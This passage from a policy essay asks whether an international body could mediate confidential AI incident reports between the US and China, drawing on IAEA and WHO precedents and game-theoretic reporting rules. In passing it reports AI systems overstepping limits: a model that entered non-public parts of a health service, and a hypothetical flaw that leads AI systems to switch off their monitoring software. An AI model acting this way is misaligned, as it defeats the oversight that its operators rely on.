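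By the end of 2025 the database listed 4,626 incidents since 1993, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). Of the 147 incidents reported in 2024, the IAEA judged that three were probably related to trafficking or malicious use and that 123 were not connected to trafficking. It lacked the information to judge the other 21 (IAEA, 2025).

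The number rose to 236 in 2025, which the IAEA attributed to governments reporting older incidents late. Only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported anything that year, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency. The other 111 may have had nothing to report, or they may have withheld reports. This is a little like the noisy channel, in which silence can hide a lost warning, except that governments rather than chance decide which reports are missing. The worst cases may therefore be the most likely to be left out.

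### When the World Health Organization may tell other countries

The International Health Regulations, the international rules on disease outbreaks, come closest to specifying when an intermediary should keep a government's secret. They require a country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international health emergency. Amendments from 2024 took effect for most countries in September 2025 and added a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency.

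Article 11 sets out what WHO may do with a notification. It can use the information to assess the event and to help the country, but unless the country agrees, it may not make the information generally available to other governments until at least one of these conditions holds:

- WHO's director-general has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease or contamination is spreading between countries.
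- Control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or the country lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- Travel or trade that may be affected requires immediate international measures.

WHO must also consult the country before releasing the information. Once a condition for release is met, WHO sends other governments what they need to respond. It may also inform the public if news of the event is already out and people need an authoritative account. The same protection applies when a country consults WHO about an event too uncertain to require notification, so a government can ask for advice about a few unusual pneumonia cases without immediately alerting its trading partners.

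WHO can also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. Article 9 requires it to assess such a report and then ask the country to verify it. The country must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the country turns down WHO's offer to work together and the risk is serious enough, Article 10 allows WHO to share what it knows with other governments.

These articles give a government a reason to report first. The restrictions in Article 11 cover what a country itself notifies, but they do not cover a newspaper story or a doctor's message in the same way. A government that expects the news to leak can gain some time and some influence over its release by telling WHO first. The incentive is weak if the government thinks it can prevent a leak. WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a local public notice and media reports, and governments still dispute how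 promptly China shared what it knew about COVID-19.

WHO protects outside sources much less than it protects governments. It has to make their information available to the countries concerned, and it may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A hospital doctor who contradicts a ministry of health therefore has to trust WHO to decide that secrecy is justified. People who report to NASA do not depend on a later judgment, because NASA returns their names to them on a strip of paper.

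In the theory, a censor adds nothing when only one side has private information. WHO counts as a censor because of its release conditions, but the result applies only partly, because WHO's decision to release a notification can depend on cases in other countries and on its own assessment, neither of which the reporting government controls.

The rule can also provide cover without any lottery. In the game about shared dangers and private setbacks, silence is revealing because both sides already know that something has gone wrong. But when WHO says nothing about a country, the reason is usually that there has been no outbreak. Suppose a country has a 2% chance each month of a local outbreak that it reports to WHO and WHO keeps confidential. After a month of silence, other governments can infer only that the chance of a hidden outbreak is about 2%, too low to justify closing a border. The cover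 disappears once they have another reason to think that something is wrong.

WHO's obligations are legal, but their enforcement is mostly political. If a country believes WHO released its information too early, the dispute goes to the World Health Assembly, where all the members sit. The country can recognize a breach because it knows what it reported and can check whether any of the conditions for release held. Some conditions are open to argument, such as whether control measures are likely to succeed. Even so, a single case can show that a release rule was broken, which is seldom possible with a rule that adds noise.

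### Filters, relays and the absence of noise

These bodies all either relay or filter the reports they receive, and none has a published rule for randomly dropping or altering warnings.

| Body | Who reports | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Mostly individuals | Identities, except in reports of crimes and accidents |
| Early notification convention | Governments | Nothing |
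| IAEA and NEA operating experience | Governments | Individual reports, from the public only |
| Trafficking database | Governments | Most details of incidents, from the public only |
| WHO | Governments | Notified events, until a release condition holds |

NASA's method works because a report can describe a problem without identifying who reported it. Thousands of pilots use the same airports, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. But only about thirty countries run nuclear power plants, and some reactor designs exist in just one or two of them, so removing the country's name from a detailed report would often do little to hide which country sent it. Even if the name stayed secret, the description of a weakness might be what the government most wanted to keep from its rivals.

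The evidence that confidentiality increases reporting is stronger for individuals than for governments. For individuals, there is a plausible before-and-after comparison and decades of experience. For governments, the figures show how many reports arrived but not how many would have arrived under different rules. The nuclear and health bodies are good evidence that rival governments will accept a common intermediary, since the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed the 1986 convention, but much weaker evidence that confidentiality makes those governments more honest.

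The designers of these systems were mostly trying to spread safety information and may never have considered adding deliberate noise, so its absence does not prove that it would fail. But a fixed rule is easier to explain and check, and an agency that randomly withheld a real warning would have to defend that choice after a disaster. When a report to NASA describes an urgent hazard, the analysts remove the names and send out the warning as quickly as they can.

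## Whether an international body could mediate AI incident reports

Governments report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks to international agencies. For AI incidents, the United States and China have so far agreed only to warn each other directly.

### The direct channel between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026. The two sides did not discuss export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said this round of trade consultations included the countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

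The agreement came a few days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The White House announced it on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which describe the channel in almost the same words. The main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due in November. ABC News reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

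The two governments would use the channel to talk directly, but many of its details were still unclear in mid-November. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November …* (EconoTimes) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report or what either should do after an alert. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, adds that the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious.

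玉渊谭天, a social media account of China's state broadcaster, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* what the November AI dialogue between China and the US should cover. It called for a shared severity scale, for rules on what to report, how quickly and with what details, and for consequences for failing to report. Even with a shared scale, each government would have a reason to give incidents the wrong grade.

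The two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article also covers his remarks on chips and trade but mentions no progress on the incident channel. Five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the AI dialogue as scheduled for November.

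Abiri also points out that incident notification starts only after something has gone wrong. A rival would benefit most from hearing about a flaw before it causes harm, but a channel for incidents may not cover such a flaw unless the governments decide that near misses and test results count as incidents.

### International bodies that already collect AI reports

Several international bodies deal with AI incidents or AI safety, but their powers are limited. In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news coverage. The OECD cannot require a government to report anything, and China is not a member.

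Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of government AI institutes in November 2024. The institutes run joint tests of AI models, so they have the technical staff that a body mediating incident reports would need. The United States was a founding member, but China was not.

Both countries belong to the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes research and covers only non-military uses. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has a mandate to receive confidential incident reports.

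The European Union has the strongest legal power. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, wherever the companies are based. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. But the AI Office can also fine these companies, so they have the same reason to be wary of it as American pilots had with the FAA.

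Some researchers have proposed bodies closer to a mediator. In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for an international body to link national AI safety authorities, arguing that no country could handle a catastrophic AI failure alone. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a center to coordinate reports of AI flaws, because a flaw in one company's model often appears in others. Both proposals aim to spread information, and neither involves deliberately blurring it.

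### The argument for a mediating body

Nobody seems to have argued publicly for an international body that blurs AI incident reports according to an announced rule. The following argument for one is the author's own, based on the game theory described earlier. The objections and replies are also the author's own, except where they cite a source.

1. Governments or AI companies know about dangers that the rival does not know about.
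2. The two sides' interests conflict, but only partly.
3. The rival can respond to a warning in more than two ways.
4. The body can bind itself to a rule for blurring reports.
5. Both governments trust the body enough to report to it and act on its messages.
6. The noise costs less than the silence it replaces.

If all six are true, the body should convey more useful warnings than the direct channel does.

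### Does each side know things the other doesn't?

A mediator can't protect a secret that the rival already has, and a rival can learn about many AI failures without receiving a warning. Huxiu cites a British research group that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. Spies may learn about others. In April, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American AI models on an industrial scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

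However, some serious failures stay hidden for months. Huxiu retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst noticed the error. CNN published the story in September, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If that is accurate, China learned about the failure from journalists.

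A government may not know about an AI incident, because companies build the most advanced systems and usually see a failure first. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. If a similar failure stayed within a company's own network, foreign governments might never hear of it, and the company's own government might not either.

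The first premise is therefore probably true, but the party with the secret is often a company. A company may worry more about regulators, competitors and lawsuits than about a foreign power. Adding noise to what the rival government hears would not address those fears. The body would need either a separate agreement to protect companies that report or to work through national authorities that already receive their reports.

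### Is the conflict only partial?

Bessent's public remarks suggest that the United States and China have both common and opposing interests. He told a New York audience in November that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

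Any single incident may not involve a mixture of shared and opposing interests. An AI agent that copies itself across the world's networks threatens both countries, so direct talk should work well. A flaw in one country's military AI purely benefits the other, and no amount of noise would make it safe to admit. If nearly all incidents fit one of these two types, a mediator would be of little use.

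The best candidates for mediation are reports of flaws in methods that laboratories in both countries use. Each country would like both sides to repair such a flaw eventually, because an accident abroad could spread, but each could exploit the flaw in the other's systems before then. One example is a flaw that leads an AI system to switch off its monitoring software.

Even for these flaws, noise protects the sender only if the receiver would lose enough by trying to exploit a weakness that doesn't exist. That may not hold for AI, because probing a rival's system can take little effort and the sender may not find out who did it. If so, the receiver will probe no matter what the body tells it, and a sender with a weakness will stay silent. This is probably the most important doubt about the second premise, and there is no public evidence on how cautious either government would be.

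### Does the rival have more than two responses?

A mediator can't help when a government receiving a warning has only two possible responses, but governments usually have options in between. For example, a government can ask its own laboratories to look for the reported flaw, which takes few resources and reveals nothing.

Under pressure, though, politicians may ignore the middle options. The Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A government that responds this way to every serious warning has only two responses in practice, even if a treaty allows more.

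The governments could reduce this risk by preparing the middle options in advance. Each grade on a shared severity scale could come with several suggested precautions, and officials could practice them before the first real warning. Without such plans, the third premise may not hold in an emergency, even though it holds in theory.

### Could the body keep to its rule?

Staff who care about AI safety would be tempted to pass on a serious warning without weakening it. An international organization would also answer to the member governments that fund it and choose its director. If a disaster followed a suppressed warning, they might replace the director even though the rule had required the suppression, and the next director would be more reluctant to follow the rule.

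Legal protection could help a little. Under a 1946 convention, nobody may search or seize the UN's archives, and a treaty could give a new body the same protection. That would keep its records out of national courts but would not stop a powerful member from privately pressuring the staff.

A better rule would delay some warnings by a few weeks instead of dropping them. It would be easier to defend because every warning would eventually arrive. The staff would have less reason to break it, and the governments could later compare dates to check that the body had followed it. But even a few weeks' delay could lead to a disaster, so this rule makes the fourth premise more plausible without guaranteeing it.

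### Would both governments trust it?

Asked about the new bilateral channel, China's foreign ministry said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). In September 2025, however, the American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

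China has founded its own international organization for AI cooperation, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Washington would be unlikely to send sensitive reports to an organization that Beijing founded. Beijing would have similar doubts about the network of AI institutes, which the United States helped to found.

A mediator would need much less authority than either government seems to have in mind when discussing AI governance. It would not write standards, inspect laboratories or punish anyone. Both sides might accept a small technical office in a country they already use for negotiations, even if they would not accept a global regulator. Both already accept the International Atomic Energy Agency as a recipient of nuclear accident reports, although it has no discretion to make those reports less precise.

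Espionage would be a bigger problem. The office would hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses in the world's most advanced AI systems, and every large intelligence agency would want it. The sealed codebooks described earlier could avoid this, because the mediator that prints them never learns the secret. But a codebook works best for a few fixed messages, such as "mild" and "serious", and a useful warning about AI usually needs technical details. The more details the office receives, the more both governments have to trust its security.

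The fifth premise is therefore the weakest at present. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that the two governments start with technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. A new body could likewise start with incidents that neither side minds admitting. It would learn little about whether governments would trust it with worse news, but it could show that it follows its procedures.

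### Does the noise cost less than silence?

A body that deliberately drops some warnings has to attract enough extra reports to make up for the loss. Suppose it drops four in ten. If governments would otherwise have believably warned each other of 20% of shared dangers, the body does better when they honestly report more than a third of those dangers to it (0.2 ÷ 0.6). If direct warnings would have covered 50%, governments must report more than 83%. If direct warnings would have covered more than 60%, the body can't match them even when governments honestly report every danger.

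In general, the share s that governments report to the body must satisfy

s > q ÷ (1 − ε)

where q is the share of dangers that direct talk would convey and ε is the share of warnings that the body drops. Nobody knows q for the United States and China. One way to estimate it would be to run the direct channel for several years and count the dangers that later came to light without a warning. The early results could mislead, since the students in the laboratory were much more honest in their first rounds of direct talk than in their last.

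The formula also gives every warning equal value. If one danger in a hundred could cause a catastrophe, losing the warning about it might outweigh everything gained from the other 99. The sixth premise is believable only if the body never blurs warnings about the worst dangers, but a sender could then exaggerate by claiming that its warning was about one of them.

### When there are only two rivals

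Removing names hides who filed a report when there are thousands of pilots, but if only the United States and China run the most advanced systems, each government knows which reports it sent, so any others must have come from its rival. Totals can also reveal who reported an incident. If a yearly bulletin lists five serious incidents and China reported three of them, China knows the United States reported the other two.

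Removing names would still hide which company had the problem, at least in a country with several leading laboratories, and that could make companies more willing to report. But removing names would not hide the country, which matters most to the two governments. The following ways around this are the author's suggestions.

Reports from other countries could, in some cases, help hide who found a flaw. People all over the world use American and Chinese models, so an institute in Singapore or Britain might discover a flaw first. If such institutes sent the body as many reports as the United States did, China would be right only half the time when it attributed an unfamiliar report to Washington. But a report about a flaw in an OpenAI model reveals an American weakness no matter who sends it.

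Mediated warnings work better for flaws in shared methods. If the international body announced that models trained in a certain way may switch off their monitoring software, the announcement could be based on an American accident, a Chinese accident or an experiment in a third country. Every laboratory would learn what to test without learning which government already uses systems with the flaw. The body could increase this uncertainty by paying independent institutes to look for such flaws.

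Decoy notices, in which the body describes weaknesses that don't exist, would also stop a government from assuming that every unfamiliar notice came from its rival. Suppose the rival gains 30 points by exploiting a real weakness and loses 100 by chasing an invented one. Three decoys for every ten real notices would then be enough to make exploitation unprofitable. If the rival loses only 3 points per decoy, because probing takes little effort, the body would need ten decoys for every real notice.

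The decoys would also waste the time of anyone who took them seriously. With ten decoys for every real notice, a precaution would be worth taking only if its benefit in a real case outweighed the burden of taking it eleven times. A rival with access to the system could test whether a detailed notice was true, while a notice too vague to test would be of little use. A body that published false safety warnings would also struggle to keep the public's trust. Decoys therefore look like a poor solution.

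Merging reports is more promising. The body could keep each government's report sealed until the other reported the same flaw, and then tell both. Neither government would reveal a weakness to its rival unless the rival had reported the same one. This needs no random noise, because a fixed rule can be enough when both sides have secrets.

Matching has two limits. It can't warn a government that has not yet found the flaw, which is when a warning would be most useful. And a government could try to learn a rival's secrets by reporting a flaw it only suspected the rival of having. The body could require test results as evidence, although a determined government might fake them. Even so, both sides would learn from a match that they shared a problem, which could be a good reason to start talking directly.

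### A possible rule

The rule sketched here is also the author's own. It treats each part of a report differently.

| Part of the report | What the body does |
|---|---|
| Company | Always removes the name |
| Country | Removes the name, and describes the method at fault instead of the product where possible |
| Timing | Sends messages on a fixed schedule and holds back some warnings at random |
| Degree of severity | Uses a few broad grades, and sometimes lowers the grade of a warning about others' systems |
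| A fix | Passes it on immediately and unchanged |
| A danger that is spreading quickly | Passes on the full report immediately |

The international body should never blur a fix, because a receiver that applied an altered one could make its systems less safe. The body can still leave out the reason for the fix. For example, it could advise laboratories to run monitoring software on a separate machine that the AI system cannot reach, without saying that anyone's system had switched off its monitor. Some fixes reveal the flaw they repair, so a government should be able to repair its own systems before it submits one.

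The body can base its timing rule on the game about shared dangers and private setbacks. In that game, the receiver does not exploit silence if at least three in ten warnings of shared dangers are missing. Suppose a government needs up to five weeks to repair a private setback. The body passes on six in ten warnings immediately and holds the rest for five weeks. During that time, the rival can't safely treat silence as a sign of weakness. Once the held warnings go out, the rival may infer a setback from continued silence, but the government will already have repaired it.

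Warnings then arrive two weeks late on average (0.4 × 5), compared with five weeks if the body held every warning until repairs were complete. Because the body holds four in ten warnings instead of the minimum of three, the rule would still work if the rival gained a third more from exploiting a setback than the body had assumed.

This rule is much easier to check than one that drops warnings for good, because the two governments can compare the date one sent a warning with the date the other received it. There is a less than 5% chance that an honest body would pass on six warnings in a row without delay, so a body that never delayed a warning would start to look suspicious after about six.

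The timing rule fails if the repair takes much longer than expected. A flaw in how a model behaves may require retraining, which can take months, and sometimes nobody knows how to remove it. The body would then have to hold some warnings for as long as the repair takes, or the sender would lose its protection. For such flaws, the two governments may have to either accept long delays or send no warnings.

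The rule for severity covers only exaggerated warnings about others' systems. Under the theory, the remedy for a government that plays down its own accidents is occasional false alarms, but the rule omits them because an invented accident could start a crisis. As a result, governments would report their own accidents to the body less honestly.

A government that wanted its rival to slow down could exploit the exception for fast-spreading dangers by labeling every warning urgent. The body should therefore require evidence that the receiver can check within hours, such as a sample of the harmful code or the address of an affected server. A warning with such evidence doesn't need noise to be believable, because the receiver doesn't have to rely on the sender's word.

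The direct channel could also undermine the rule. A sender that suspected the body of holding back its warning could repeat the warning directly, and silence would again reveal a setback. The rule works only if the governments disregard such direct warnings unless they come with evidence. That would be awkward to agree on, since they set up the direct channel to warn each other.

### Speed and reliability

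People who design hotlines usually try to make sure every message arrives, so a system that deliberately delays messages seems to contradict their aim. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis begins. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system that could prevent conflicts from starting or escalating.

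Speed matters most when the danger grows quickly. If the number of affected computers doubles every six hours, a delay of two days makes the problem 256 times larger. No plausible gain in honesty would justify that delay, so the sketched rule exempts spreading dangers.

Speed also matters when the rival can already see that something has happened. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one country could mistake a technical event in the other for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network during a badly configured test. China knows about the intrusion but not whether anyone intended it. The American government has to explain quickly that it was an accident and offer evidence, such as the agent's activity logs. Adding noise to that message could only make retaliation more likely.

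Noise is better suited to a flaw that has not yet caused harm outside the laboratory. The rival doesn't know about it, a few weeks' delay may be tolerable, and the government that found it has time to consider staying silent. A hotline does little in such a case because, although it can deliver a warning within seconds, it doesn't give the government a reason to send one.

The body can also apply a noisy rule over a reliable link. During the Cold War, operators in Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour, so that either side would soon notice if the hotline failed. The body could similarly send each government an encrypted message of the same length every day. If no message came, the government would know the link was broken. If the message contained no warning, the government would know the link was working but not whether the body was withholding one.

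Two separate arrangements would therefore make more sense than one. The direct channel could carry emergency messages and explanations of events both sides can see, quickly and unchanged. The mediating body could handle undisclosed flaws on its slower schedule. The hardest cases would be flaws that seemed suited to the body but suddenly began to spread. The body would need staff on duty at all hours who could release a held warning as soon as that happened, and both governments would have to accept that they might sometimes release one by mistake.
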